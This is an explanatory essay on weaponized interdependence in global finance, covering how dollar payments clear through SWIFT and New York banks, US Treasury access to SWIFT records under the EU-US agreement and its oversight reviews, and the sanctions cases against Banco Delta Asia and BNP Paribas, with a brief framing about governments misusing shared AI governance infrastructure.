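# Weaponized Interdependence in Finance, and What It Implies for Shared AI Safety Infrastructure

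## How dollar payments cross borders, and what weaponized interdependence means

Weaponized interdependence is a state's use of its authority over the central points of a shared network to gather information on others or exclude them. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out the idea in a 2019 article, *Weaponized Interdependence*. Their financial case study was SWIFT, the Belgium-based cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks but does not move the money. The other main financial system is dollar clearing, through which banks settle dollar payments with each other, mostly using US banks. Since 2001 the United States and the European Union have used these systems to trace money and shut out banks in Iran, Russia and elsewhere.

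People who work on AI governance have reason to study that record because some of the shared systems they propose, such as registries of advanced chips and common tests of AI models, would gather information about many countries in a few places. A government with authority over those places might use them as governments have used the payment system. How far the comparison holds depends on the mechanics of the financial system, most of which can be illustrated with a single payment.

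### One payment, step by step

Suppose a furniture shop in Nairobi buys $100,000 of chairs from a factory outside Hanoi. Neither company trades with the United States, but they agreed on a price in dollars, as companies commonly do. Using 2015 figures, McDowell estimates in *Payments Power* that the United States accounts for about 10 percent of world trade, but that traders settle roughly half of world trade in dollars.

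The shop's bank keeps its dollars in a correspondent account, which is an account one bank holds at another to make and receive payments in a foreign currency. This account is at Bank A in New York. The factory's bank in Hanoi has a correspondent account at Bank B, also in New York.

A funds transfer has two parts, the instructions and the movement of the money, and different systems handle them. FFIEC's *Risks Associated with Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, part of the manual that US regulators publish for bank examiners, makes this division. SWIFT handles instructions. The Nairobi bank sends two SWIFT messages at about the same time. One, in a format called MT 103, goes to the Hanoi bank with the names of the shop and the factory and notice that the money is coming by way of New York. The other, an MT 202 COV, goes to Bank A with an order to pay Bank B for the Hanoi bank's account.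 Bankers call this a cover payment. (The MT formats belong to an older generation. Federal Reserve Financial Services announced in July 2025 that Fedwire, one of the two US settlement systems, had moved to a newer standard, ISO 20022. The steps are the same.)

| Step | Change in the books | Who could see or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The shop orders the payment | The Nairobi bank takes $100,000 off the shop's balance | Kenya, through a bank it licenses |
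| 2. The SWIFT messages go out | None | The EU and Belgium, whose law binds SWIFT, could bar either bank from the network; the US Treasury has had access to SWIFT records since the attacks of 2001 |
| 3. Bank A receives the cover order | Bank A takes $100,000 off the Nairobi bank's account | The United States, through Bank A, which must check the names |
| 4. Bank A pays Bank B over Fedwire or CHIPS | On Fedwire, the Federal Reserve lowers Bank A's balance and raises Bank B's | The United States, which has jurisdiction over both systems and whose central bank runs Fedwire |
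| 5. Bank B receives the money | Bank B adds $100,000 to the Hanoi bank's account | The United States, through Bank B |
| 6. The Hanoi bank pays its customer | The Hanoi bank adds $100,000 to the factory's balance | Vietnam, through a bank it licenses |

The dollars never leave the United States. The Nairobi bank ends with a smaller claim on Bank A, and the Hanoi bank ends with a larger claim on Bank B. If both had kept their accounts at the same New York bank, that bank would have debited one and credited the other without needing a settlement system. McDowell's example, a payment from Argentina to Kansas through J.P. Morgan, works this way.

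The Federal Reserve Banks own Fedwire, which settles more than $4.7 trillion on an average day. A Fedwire payment is final once the Federal Reserve credits the receiving bank or notifies it. CHIPS is a private system owned by banks. According to The Clearing House's *CHIPS Network Volume and Value Statistics* (2026), it had 42 participants in 2025 and carried about $2.0 trillion a day, in payments that averaged $3.2 million. A CHIPS participant need not be American, but it must have a regulated presence in the United States, which puts it under US law. Some dollar payments settle elsewhere. McDowell lists clearing centres in Hong Kong, Manila, Singapore and Tokyo where US rules do not directly apply, and describes their share as small.

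At step 3, Bank A's software checks the names in the message against the sanctions list kept by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that administers sanctions. If the factory is on the list of people and companies whose assets US persons must block, Bank A has to freeze the $100,000 and report it, and neither the shop nor the factory gets the money.

This check works only if the message names the customers. Until November 2009, banks could send the cover order as a plain MT 202, an interbank order that did not have to identify the customers. SWIFT then introduced the MT 202 COV, which has mandatory fields for both customers. The FFIEC warns that a bank without this information cannot screen a cover payment for sanctions or monitor it for suspicious activity. Because these payments passed through New York, the United States had the power to stop them well before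 New York banks could reliably tell whose payments they were.

### Losing SWIFT and losing the dollar

Removal from SWIFT and loss of dollar clearing are different penalties, though news reports often conflate them. A bank removed from SWIFT loses its usual means of sending instructions in every currency, but its accounts at other banks stay open. It can still try to send orders by e-mail, fax, telephone or telex, all of which FFIEC lists as possible channels. A bank that loses dollar clearing loses its dollar accounts at other banks. It can send a valid SWIFT message to New York, but Bank A will refuse it, while its messages about euros or yuan go through as before.

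Different governments also control the two levers. SWIFT says on its sanctions page that, as a Belgian company, it must follow EU regulations and cannot choose which country's sanctions to apply. Washington controls access to US correspondent accounts.

In February 2022 the US Treasury (2022) gave US financial institutions 30 days to close any correspondent accounts they held for Sberbank, a Russian bank, and told them to reject its future transactions. The Treasury explained that Sberbank's dollar payments would fail when they reached a US institution. The order cut off the bank's access to dollar payments but did not remove it from SWIFT.

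The Russian Agricultural Bank had nearly the reverse experience. The EU cut it off from SWIFT in June 2022. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-US allowed JPMorgan payment route for Russian agricultural exports* (2023), the United States let JPMorgan process payments for it the next year, as part of an effort to save the deal that let Ukraine export grain through the Black Sea. Japan Today carried a later report that JPMorgan had handled one payment and might handle another 40. So a bank cut off from SWIFT could still clear dollars if Washington allowed it. Reuters' Russian source called the transactions "difficult" and said the route could close at any time and was no substitute for reconnection. Moscow was demanding reconnection in the grain talks at the time, so the source had some reason to understate the route's value, but a route that depends on one bank and a revocable permission is plainly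 worse than ordinary access.

### Primary and secondary sanctions

Primary sanctions are prohibitions that bind persons and transactions within the sanctioning state's own jurisdiction. The Sberbank order, for example, binds US financial institutions. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026*, a guide for lawyers, explains that a payment in dollars, or one that passes through the US financial system, counts as a link to the United States, and that a foreigner who causes a US person to break the rules can also be liable. If the chair factory were on OFAC's list, the shop in Nairobi could be liable under US law without ever knowingly dealing with an American.

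Secondary sanctions are penalties threatened against foreigners for dealings with a target that fall outside the sanctioning state's jurisdiction. Suppose the shop pays the listed factory in euros through banks in Frankfurt, and no US person takes part. The primary prohibition does not apply, but Washington can still warn the Frankfurt banks that they will lose their accounts in New York if they keep handling such payments. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions* describes the purpose as deterring third parties from doing business with the primary target.

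The Bank of Dandong, in China, is a real example. In 2017 the Treasury barred US banks from holding correspondent accounts for it because the Treasury believed it was laundering money for North Korea. McDowell counts this as a secondary sanction, although its legal basis was an anti-money-laundering provision, Section 311 of the Patriot Act. The order is almost the same as the one against Sberbank, since both require US banks to close accounts, but Sberbank was itself the target, while the Treasury acted against Dandong because of its business with North Korea.

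Zoffer argues in *The Dollar and the United States' Exorbitant Power to Sanction* that US sanctions on a target often become secondary sanctions in practice, without any separate threat. A foreign bank that must choose between one suspect client and its access to dollars drops the client, because without dollars it cannot serve the rest of its customers.

### Why networks grow hubs

That threat works because there are so few ways around New York. Farrell and Newman explain this with network theory. A network consists of nodes, here banks, and the ties between them, here accounts or messaging links. A node's degree is the number of ties it has. As a network grows, its ties usually concentrate on a few nodes, called hubs, through which a large share of all connections runs.

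One cause is preferential attachment, which means that newcomers tend to link to nodes that already have many links. In the simplest model, published by the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert in 1999, the chance that a newcomer links to a given node is *k*/*K*, where *k* is the node's degree and *K* is the sum of all degrees in the network. A bank with 40 ties is then ten times as likely to gain the next one as a bank with four, so the gap between them tends to grow. As the network grows, the share of nodes with degree *k* falls off roughly as 1/*k*³, so most nodes have few links and a small number have very many. Farrell and Newman do not claim that payment networks fit this curve exactly. For their argument, it is enough that degree is very unequal.

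Network effects also push toward centralization. A service becomes more valuable to each user as others join, so a bank choosing a messaging system, or a trader choosing a currency, does best to choose what everyone else uses. A central system also needs far fewer links. SWIFT connects more than 11,000 institutions with one link each, while connecting every pair directly would take about 60 million. Institutions at the center also handle more business and learn more from it, which gives others another reason to stay connected to them.

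Banks are also locked in to SWIFT. A bank that dislikes it gains nothing by leaving on its own, because its correspondent banks still use it. A rival has to offer something better and also persuade many banks to switch together. SWIFT began as one of several competing schemes in the 1970s and was close to a monopoly by the end of the century.

Businesses built the hubs to save money or to dominate a market, and governments only later noticed that the hubs could be used as weapons. Drezner adds in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* that US Treasury officials at first resisted using the country's financial position for sanctions, thinking this would backfire, and were later surprised by how strong the results were.

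### Two effects and two conditions

A state with authority over a hub can use it in two ways. The panopticon effect is the power to observe others because their traffic passes through a hub the state can reach legally or physically. Farrell and Newman named it after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer could watch everybody. The chokepoint effect is the power to limit or deny others' use of a hub. In the Nairobi example, searching SWIFT's records uses the panopticon effect, and freezing the payment at Bank A uses the chokepoint effect.

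The idea of using economic networks to watch and disrupt rivals is older than computers. Before 1914 London was the centre of world trade finance and insurance, which let British planners see where strategic goods were going. Britain also had a near monopoly of the communications that trade relied on, and it drew up extensive plans to use that position to disrupt its enemies' economies.

Farrell and Newman argue that a state must meet two conditions to weaponize a hub. First, it needs legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub, and if several states share jurisdiction, they may have to act together. Second, it needs suitable domestic institutions, meaning laws that allow it to demand data or order exclusions and an agency that can carry this out. The United States has such an agency, OFAC. The EU had SWIFT on its territory, but it had no equivalent office and its decision-making was fragmented.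 Farrell and Newman doubt that the EU would have cut off Iran's banks in 2012 without American pressure.

They compare finance with the internet to show that the second condition matters. Much of the world's internet traffic passed through US companies and cables, and US law let intelligence agencies collect data from them on a vast scale. Yet the US government seldom ordered those companies to cut foreigners off. According to the theory, this was because it had institutions for surveillance but not for exclusion.

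The comparison is suggestive, but it does not isolate the cause. Farrell and Newman give another reason for American restraint: several administrations thought an open internet served US interests. From outside, it is hard to tell whether a government is unwilling or unable to use a chokepoint. They call their two histories a plausibility probe, which is a fair description. Jurisdiction is the firmer of the two conditions because one can check in advance where the hub is and whose law binds its operator. It is harder to say beforehand which institutions count as suitable, and governments can build new ones, as the United States did after September 2001.

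### What the theory excludes

Much economic pressure has nothing to do with hubs. A country with a large market can threaten to close it, and the bigger the market, the worse the threat. But the United States can stop the payment between the shop and the factory even though neither sells anything to Americans. In McDowell's figures, the United States accounts for a tenth of world trade but the dollar settles half of it, which gives a rough idea of how much further the dollar network reaches than US trade does. Market size and control of a hub are partly connected as sources of power, since a large economy helps make its currency attractive.

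Drezner notes that dependence between two countries is easier to change than dependence on a whole network. A state that buys most of its gas from one neighbour is vulnerable to that neighbour, and Russia has exploited such dependence by cutting off gas. The remedy is to find another supplier, however expensive. By contrast, a bank that loses dollar clearing can look for a friendlier bank in a third country, but that bank also needs dollars and so has the same reason to refuse.

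By contrast, Farrell and Newman regard the world oil market as too diversified to have a single point of control, so their theory does not apply to it, however much countries depend on oil. Drezner complains that commentators now call almost anything "weaponized", and warns that US officials may provoke needless conflict if they see weaponized interdependence everywhere. He would presumably want them to apply the test above, which is to identify the hub and then ask who has authority over it.

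### The view that networks spread power

The theory of weaponized interdependence was a response to a more hopeful one. In *Power and Interdependence*, Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye described a world in which states and many other kinds of actors dealt with each other over many issues, and force was of limited use. They knew that one side could depend more on the other. They accepted that the United States looked, at first approximation, like the hub of the global networks that came later, but they thought it a mistake to picture a hub with spokes, because there were several possible hubs and the outer nodes would connect to each other over time. They expected dependence to become more mutual, and a state that hurt others through the network to hurt itself as well.

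Anne-Marie Slaughter took this further, replacing the image of a chessboard with that of a web. If many paths connect any two points, power lies in bringing the right partners together. She called this "power with" others rather than "power over" them. She still expected some states to be better connected than others, and Drezner quotes her prediction that the best connected would be "the central player", with the United States well ahead. She expected that player to use its position to set agendas and encourage innovation.

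The two sides agree on more than the labels suggest, but they differ over whether the lopsidedness fades and what states do with it while it lasts. The financial evidence suggests that it persists, as Farrell and Newman argue, at least over a few decades. Banks converged on SWIFT, and CHIPS has fewer participants now than in 2011, though it carries more money. Keohane and Nye could still be right over a longer period, and Farrell and Newman allow for that, since they expect states that fear exclusion to look for other routes. Governments have plainly used financial hubs to coerce, but this does not refute the idea that mutual dependence restrains them, because nobody can count how often a government held back for fear of harming itself.

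### Technical bodies and politics

A related belief is that technical cooperation can be kept out of politics by leaving decisions to technical bodies and rules, an approach called depoliticization. SWIFT is close to a model case. Its member institutions own it and elect its board. The central banks of the G10 countries and the European Central Bank oversee it, focusing on security and resilience. A wider forum set up in 2012 brought in other central banks, including those of China and Russia.

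SWIFT (2014) called itself a "neutral global cooperative" when responding to calls to disconnect Israel and Russia. SWIFT (2022) used the words "politically neutral" in the notice that announced the removal of seven Russian banks and three Belarusian ones under EU regulations. This is consistent with the company's account of its role, which is that governments make sanctions decisions and it has no authority to do so. But even a neutral operator gives the network's other users no protection from the governments it is legally bound to obey. SWIFT has also acted without such a duty, by its own account, when it suspended some Iranian banks in November 2018, citing the stability of the financial system rather than an EU order.

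Technical decisions can have political effects even when nobody presents them as political. For example, the MT 202 COV changed the fields in a message format, which gave banks in New York the customer names they needed to apply US sanctions.

The belief that a network is neutral may help hubs form. Drezner suggests that states are less wary of joining a network built by private firms or nonprofits than one run by a foreign government, and that years without coercion reassure them further. He points to energy and transport, where governments have been more visibly in charge, potential members more cautious, and attempts to weaponize the networks less successful.

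## How the US Treasury gained access to SWIFT's records

SWIFT grew in the way Drezner describes, as a private network that no government appeared to control. The banks that founded it were afraid of depending on a competitor. In the early 1970s, banks sent payment instructions abroad by telegram and telex, over the lines of national telecommunications companies, which were slow and insecure. First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, had developed its own system, MARTI, and hoped to profit by spreading it to other banks. Farrell and Newman write that this worried European banks and First National City's American rivals. In 1973, according to SWIFT's *Our story*, 239 banks from 15 countries formed SWIFT as a cooperative to carry their messages. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London.

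The service went live in 1977 with 518 institutions in 22 countries. Vault's *Swift*, a company profile, reports that it carried 10 million messages in less than a year. (Farrell and Newman give about 3,000 for 1977, but that would be only about six per member.) Around 2010, Institutional Investor's *Chris Church*, a profile of a SWIFT executive, reported 9,000 users in 209 countries and 15.4 million messages a day. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions were sending more than 6.5 billion messages a year.

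European competition law contributed to this growth. La Poste, the French post office, ran banking services and applied to join, but SWIFT turned it down because it was not a traditional bank. The European Commission said in 1997 that SWIFT had a monopoly on international payment messages and therefore had to open its membership. SWIFT agreed to change its rules, and the Commission suspended its case. Farrell and Newman argue that more institutions then joined and came to depend on the network. The Commission's intervention therefore put more of the world's payment records into SWIFT's archive.

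### From refusal to subpoena

Governments had noticed the archive well before 2001. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records to trace illicit money. SWIFT refused, and the Task Force had no power to compel it. SWIFT argued that it was a carrier, like a telephone company, and that the authorities should ask the banks that had made the payments. Lenny Schrank, a former head of SWIFT, later said this was when "we first began to think the unthinkable", which was that authorities might want the company's data.

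After the attacks of September 2001, US Treasury officials concluded that they could lawfully subpoena SWIFT's records. SWIFT describes the orders as administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without first going to a judge. They were hard to resist because SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia. According to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), SWIFT stored all the relevant messages on two identical servers, one in Europe and one in the United States, until the end of 2009. A euro payment from Madrid to Milan therefore left a record in the United States even if no American bank was involved. The United States could see only dollar payments through dollar clearing, but SWIFT's records covered every currency.

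The Treasury called its project the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program and kept it secret until the *New York Times* revealed it in June 2006. The following year the Treasury published a description of its controls on the data. The European Commission appointed an independent person to check compliance with these controls, and that person twice reported that the Treasury was following them, according to the preamble of the European Union's *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (2010), the treaty that now governs the program.

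### The data moves to Europe

On 1 January 2010 SWIFT split its system into a European zone and an American one. Messages stored only in the European zone no longer had a copy in Virginia that the Treasury could subpoena.

The EU and the United States had prepared for this with an interim deal dated 30 November 2009, which needed the European Parliament's consent. The US government sent Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner to argue for the programme, but Parliament rejected the deal in February 2010. Without Parliament's consent, the EU could not join the agreement and had to stop applying it, according to the subsequent notice reproduced in Statewatch's *EU-USA*.

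The Commission drafted a new negotiating mandate within weeks. According to EUbusiness' *New EU-US negotiations on bank data transfers on the cards* (2010), the draft called for strong protection of personal data and committed the Commission to keeping Parliament informed at every stage. A-Team Insight's *Draft agreement for EU-US data sharing on the table* attributes Parliament's change of position to the prospect of a European system that would analyse the data in Europe and send the Treasury only what concerned particular suspects. The responsible committee backed the new text by 41 votes to 9. The Green member Jan Philipp Albrecht objected in Greens/EFA's *Bank Data Agreement* (2010) that the larger parties had damaged Parliament's authority and the EU's negotiating position on data protection. Parliament gave its consent on 8 July, and the agreement took effect on 1 August.

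### The safeguards, and what the reviews found

The agreement gives a US Treasury request legal force in the EU. The Treasury serves the request on SWIFT in the United States, under US law, and sends a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. The request must specify the categories of data, justify the need for them and be as narrow as possible. It may not cover the Single Euro Payments Area, the common scheme for euro transfers within Europe. Once Europol confirms that these conditions are met, the request binds SWIFT in the EU as well. SWIFT itself then sends the data, so the Treasury does not get to search SWIFT's systems.

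The requests are narrow only in a relative sense. They select messages by type and region, and each normally covers four weeks, so the Treasury receives a large number of messages from people under no suspicion. It will not disclose how many messages it receives, arguing that detailed figures would help terrorists avoid the message types and regions it collects.

The sixth joint review by the EU and the United States covered the three years to November 2021. Europol received 33 requests, took two days on average to check each one, and never had to ask for more information. The European Commission credits this to better paperwork from the Treasury. But the figures would be the same if the check had become a formality, and Europol has a reason to be lenient because it receives many of the leads that the data generate. The EU reviewers were satisfied with Europol's work but stressed that it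 must keep its cooperation with the Americans on terrorist threats separate from its checks on their requests.

Separate rules limit how the Treasury may use the data it receives. An analyst may search for a person or organisation only if existing information gives reason to believe the subject has a link to terrorism or its financing, and must enter that reason before the system will run the search. The agreement between the European Union and the United States also bans data mining, automated profiling and any connection to other databases. These limits are especially important because the director of OFAC, the sanctions office, gives final approval to each request for data. The messages could also help OFAC find, for example, companies trading with Iran, but the agreement forbids that use.

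Overseers enforce the search rules from inside the Treasury. SWIFT appoints three of them full-time and the Commission appoints another. They can watch searches as they happen, demand further justification and block any search that breaks the rules. In the three years under review they checked all 29,807 searches, queried 697 and blocked 114 (about one in 260) as too broad.

The reviewers also examined 20 searches themselves and found no violations. That is weak evidence on its own, because even if one search in ten had broken the rules, a random sample of 20 would show no violations about 12 percent of the time. The overseers' checks on every search are much stronger evidence if the overseers are strict. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict they are, since much of the material is classified and the reviewers had to sign non-disclosure agreements.

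The Treasury must delete data within five years of receiving them unless an analyst has extracted them in a search. It broke this rule once in the review period, when staff copying raw data to new storage accidentally kept some that were due for deletion. The Treasury found the mistake in September 2020 and deleted the data a week later, with auditors watching. Analysts could not have searched that copy, so the harm was probably small.

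The treatment of extracted data is a more serious weakness. The Treasury may keep extracted messages for as long as an investigation needs them. But a message counts as extracted once an analyst has opened it, and analysts close most messages after a few seconds because they are useless. A message that an analyst opened and found irrelevant could stay in the database longer than one nobody had looked at. The reviewers received no assurance that the Treasury would ever delete such messages, and in three years it had not identified any extracted data for deletion. The Treasury was working on a software change that would put unused messages back under the five-year rule.

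The Treasury may share with other countries only what it finds through individual searches, and only for counter-terrorism. If it knows the information concerns an EU citizen or resident, it needs consent from that person's government before giving the information to a country outside the EU, except in an emergency or where the US already has a sharing arrangement with that government. The Treasury supplied 132 reports to non-EU countries during the review period and told the reviewers it had never used the emergency exception.

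Individuals can ask, through their national data protection authority, whether the Treasury has respected their rights, but they cannot find out whether it holds their data. The Treasury received no such requests during the review period, so the reviewers could not tell how well the procedure worked.

The European Commission concluded overall in *On the joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) that both sides were applying the agreement properly. It had reached much the same conclusion after the first review in 2011. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, also judged the programme well designed in 2020, though its staff recommended clearer written guidance for analysts and a bigger role for privacy experts.

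These controls apply only to data obtained under the agreement. In 2013 the press reported allegations that the US National Security Agency had been tapping SWIFT's data by other means. Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended, although it could not order this itself, as Out-Law News explained. Cecilia Malmström, the EU commissioner responsible, told members of Parliament that she was not satisfied with the American answers, according to Finextra's *US stonewalling on NSA/Swift snooping allegations*. The agreement remained in force. The Treasury has since assured reviewers that no US agency has collected messages from SWIFT in the EU outside the agreement since August 2010. The overseers cannot confirm this, because covert copying by an agency would not appear in the Treasury's search logs.

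### Why European governments accepted the programme

European governments accepted the surveillance partly because of American pressure and partly because they wanted the results. Farrell and Newman argue that the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly approved of it as long as the United States shared what it found. Privacy law made it harder for European governments to collect such data themselves. Under the agreement, they can ask the Treasury to run searches for them, and the Treasury also sends them leads without being asked.

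European authorities made 15 requests in the first six months of the agreement, or between two and three a month. In the sixth review period they made 508, about 14 a month, and received 47,845 leads in reply. The Treasury sent another 10,884 without being asked. Almost half of all the leads from the programme went to Europe. According to EU Reporter's *EU-US co-operation on tackling terrorist financing continues to produce results*, earlier leads had helped investigate the attacks in Stockholm, Barcelona and Turku.

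These numbers show that European police find the programme worth using, but they are a poor measure of how much terrorism it has prevented. A single search can produce hundreds of leads, and the Treasury complains that European authorities often fail to report whether the leads were useful. The reviewers saw classified case files in which, they wrote, the data had played a decisive or important role, but the public cannot check those files.

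The prospect of a European system helped win Parliament's consent, but no such system existed at the start of 2026. That February, the European Commission's counter-terrorism agenda announced a study of how to build an EU system for retrieving financial data, with 2030 as the target date. Parliament had wanted a European system so that bulk data transfers to the United States could end, whereas the Commission now wants one to fill gaps in surveillance, including payments within the Single Euro Payments Area. The Commission still describes the American programme as a source of valuable leads.

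### Four legal processes

Farrell and Newman stress businesses' role in building SWIFT. Heath (2025), in *Constructing a global panopticon*, argues from the same history that law helped create the conditions for surveillance at several points. Heath names four legal processes that make a network usable for surveillance: herding, enclosure, legibility and jurisdictional politics. The events above offer a plausible example of each, if the terms are taken in their ordinary senses.

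"Herding" suggests rules that push users onto one network, as the Commission's 1997 position did when it opened SWIFT to institutions that SWIFT had excluded. "Enclosure" suggests moving an activity from an open space into one whose owner controls access. Banks did something like this when they left the public telex lines for a cooperative with its own membership rules and records.

Legibility means being easy for an outsider to read. SWIFT developed message standards so that banks with different languages and computer systems would interpret data in the same way. Standard fields also make it practical to search millions of payments for one name. Jurisdictional politics covers the struggle over whose law applies to the data, from the Virginia subpoenas to the 2010 agreement.

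In their two conditions, Farrell and Newman treat jurisdiction over a hub largely as a given, but here SWIFT and then the EU changed it within a year. SWIFT moved its storage of European messages out of the Treasury's direct reach, and seven months later the EU restored access by treaty. Anyone designing a shared network could look for similar decisions in advance, such as where to store the backup copy.

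Of the four processes, herding is the least convincing explanation of SWIFT's dominance. The Commission acted in 1997 because SWIFT already had a monopoly, so network effects must have produced most of that dominance before then. Heath presents the essay as a proof of concept, and it rests on the same case that Farrell and Newman used. Only studies of other networks can show whether the four processes explain surveillance elsewhere.

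## Banco Delta Asia and BNP Paribas: how dollar clearing extends US law abroad

Subpoenas for SWIFT's records let the Treasury see payments, but its power to stop them rests mostly on dollar clearing. The United States has used that power against foreigners in two ways. It can order US banks to close a foreign bank's accounts, which cuts that bank off from dollars, as the Treasury did to Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau. It can also punish foreigners for dollar payments that have already passed through New York, as prosecutors did to BNP Paribas, the largest bank in France.

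### Section 311

Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which became law in October 2001, lets the Treasury name a foreign bank, a whole country, a class of transactions or a type of account as a "primary money laundering concern". The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that applies the law, does not have to prove a crime. According to its *Finding That Banco Delta Asia SARL Is a Financial Institution of Primary Money Laundering Concern* (2005), it needs "reasonable grounds" and must first consult the Secretary of State and the Attorney General. If a bank sues, the Treasury can give the judge classified evidence that the bank never sees.

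After such a finding, the Treasury can choose among five "special measures". The first four make US banks keep records or collect information about the target, which strengthens the panopticon effect. The fifth uses the chokepoint effect by banning US banks from holding correspondent accounts for the target or setting conditions on those accounts. To impose a ban, the Treasury normally publishes a proposal, takes comments and then issues a final rule. In Banco Delta Asia's case, 18 months passed between the proposal and the rule, but most of the damage came in the first week after the proposal.

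### The run on Banco Delta Asia

Banco Delta Asia was the fourth-smallest commercial bank in Macau, a Chinese territory with its own financial regulator. It had about 340 employees and eight branches. On 15 September 2005, the US Treasury named it a money-laundering concern and proposed the fifth measure. In *Treasury Designates Banco Delta Asia as Primary Money Laundering Concern*, Under Secretary Stuart Levey called the bank a "willing pawn" of the North Korean government. The Treasury alleged that the bank had served North Korean agencies and front companies for over 20 years, and that senior staff had accepted counterfeit dollars and agreed to circulate them.

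The proposal did not yet bind anyone, but depositors withdrew $133 million of the bank's $390 million in six days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No more gambling on North Korea*. The day after the announcement, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority alerted the banks it supervised and put a manager into Banco Delta Asia's Hong Kong subsidiary. Macau's government took over the bank itself and froze about 50 North Korean accounts holding roughly $25 million. US banks quickly stopped dealing with Banco Delta Asia, Zoffer writes.

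Banks elsewhere then began to avoid North Korea. In December 2005 FinCEN warned US banks that North Korea might try to open accounts with them instead, and encouraged banks worldwide to take similar precautions. Levey carried the message to several countries. By April 2006 at least two dozen financial institutions had restricted or ended their dealings with North Korea, according to *North Korea and Banco Delta Asia*, a chronology by the National Committee on North Korea, a US group that favours engagement with the country.

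The Congressional Research Service (2006) called this a "financial chain reaction" and noted that banks were also turning away some legitimate traders. This is known as de-risking, when banks drop lawful clients because sanctions make them seem too risky or costly to serve. Nigel Cowie, a British banker who ran a small bank for foreigners in Pyongyang, told the Los Angeles Times that much legitimate business had suffered.

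In *Prepared Remarks of Stuart Levey Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence*, Levey later said that banks around the world had made "independent determinations" to avoid North Korea. Their decisions were independent in the narrow sense that no US rule compelled them. But the Treasury had spent months telling them about the risk, and they had just seen what a Treasury accusation could do to a bank.

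The same thing happened to ABLV, a Latvian bank. FinCEN proposed the fifth measure against it on 16 February 2018, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and eight days later the European Central Bank announced that ABLV would close. FinCEN eventually withdrew both its finding and its proposal, so the ban never took effect.

### Why the Treasury chose a small bank

Banco Delta Asia's main owner, Stanley Au, contested the Treasury's case in *Petition of Mr. Stanley Au and Delta Asia Group (Holdings) Ltd* (Au 2007). He told FinCEN that North Korean business had produced only about 7 percent of the bank's revenue and that the bank sent its wholesale dollar deposits to HSBC, which checked them for counterfeits. He also pointed out that Ernst & Young had reviewed the bank's files without finding that any laundering took place. The Treasury, which had the same review, called the bank's controls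 grossly inadequate. Levey said the Treasury's investigation had confirmed the original findings and uncovered links to weapons proliferation. Outsiders can hardly settle the dispute, because Au was defending his own bank and the Treasury may rely on evidence it does not publish.

The evidence is better on why the Treasury picked this bank. Au quotes David Asher, a former State Department official who helped design the action, as saying that the bank "had never been the main offender" in Macau. Asher called it an easy target because it was too small for its failure to bring down the financial system. Au chose quotations that suited him, but Asher had no obvious reason to help him. Section 311 also gives the Treasury a reason to choose small banks, since officials must consider whether a measure would seriously disrupt international payments.

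### Returning the $25 million

North Korea responded to the freeze by boycotting the six-country talks on its nuclear programme. US officials insisted that the banking case was separate, but they ended up negotiating over it. In February 2007 the six countries reached an agreement with a 60-day first phase, and both sides understood that the United States would resolve the Banco Delta Asia dispute in that time.

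On 14 March the Treasury made its ban on the bank final. Five days later the Treasury official Daniel Glaser announced, in *Statement by DAS Glaser on the Disposition of DPRK-Related Funds*, that the two governments had agreed on what to do with the money. It would go to an account that North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank held at the Bank of China in Beijing, and the ban would stay in place.

No bank would take a transfer from Banco Delta Asia, for fear of becoming the Treasury's next target. The ban applied to US banks, so Macau was legally free to release the funds and a foreign bank was free to accept them. Wachovia, a US bank, considered handling the money in May but did not go ahead. North Korea could have collected cash, but most analysts thought it insisted on a bank transfer because it wanted to re-enter the financial system. There were also smaller obstacles. An investor in Cowie's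 bank threatened to sue if the share belonging to the bank's customers went to North Korea, and some account holders had reportedly died.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York finally took the money on 14 June, after the Treasury promised that nobody would suffer for helping. The New York Fed sent it to Russia's central bank, which passed it to Dalcombank, a commercial bank in the Russian Far East. According to Trend's *Dalcombank transfers Macao funds to N. Korea* (2007), Dalcombank acted only after a formal request from Russia's finance ministry and an exchange of letters between the Russian foreign ministry and the US embassy. It paid the Foreign Trade Bank on 25 June, about ten weeks after the 60 days ran out. Six Republican members of Congress asked government auditors whether the transfer had broken US money-laundering law.

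An announcement from the Treasury was enough to start the exclusion but not to end it, because banks were reacting to what they thought the Treasury might do next. A verbal assurance about one transfer did little to change their expectations while the ban remained. The theory of weaponized interdependence concentrates on the power to deny access to a hub. Here the power to restore access was much weaker, which made the freeze hard to use in bargaining. The freeze may still have helped, since NCNK reports a view that talks about the bank made North Korea more willing to sign the February agreement. But it had also kept North Korea away from the nuclear talks before then.

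Banco Delta Asia survived under government management and spent years fighting the ban, although Zoffer writes that it collapsed. FinCEN took almost nine years to answer a petition the bank filed in 2010, then rejected it because the agency still considered the bank's controls inadequate. In August 2020, FinCEN lifted the ban to settle a lawsuit and promised to reassess the bank (*Repeal of Special Measure Involving Banco Delta Asia (BDA)*, 2020).

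### How a foreign payment breaks US law

BNP Paribas kept its dollar accounts but was prosecuted over payments it had already handled. In 2014 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate US sanctions by processing billions of dollars for sanctioned clients. Bharara (2014), in *Statement Of Manhattan U.S. Attorney Preet Bharara On The Guilty Plea*, said the bank had opened US financial markets to Sudan, Iran and Cuba. The bank paid a total of $8.97 billion, according to BNP Paribas Fortis' *BNP Paribas Reaches An Agreement With The American Authorities*. Lester (2014), in *BNP Paribas settles claim of US sanctions violations*, reported that it also pleaded guilty in a New York state court to falsifying business records and accepted a temporary ban. The ban stopped the bank from clearing dollars in New York for some of its business lines for a year.

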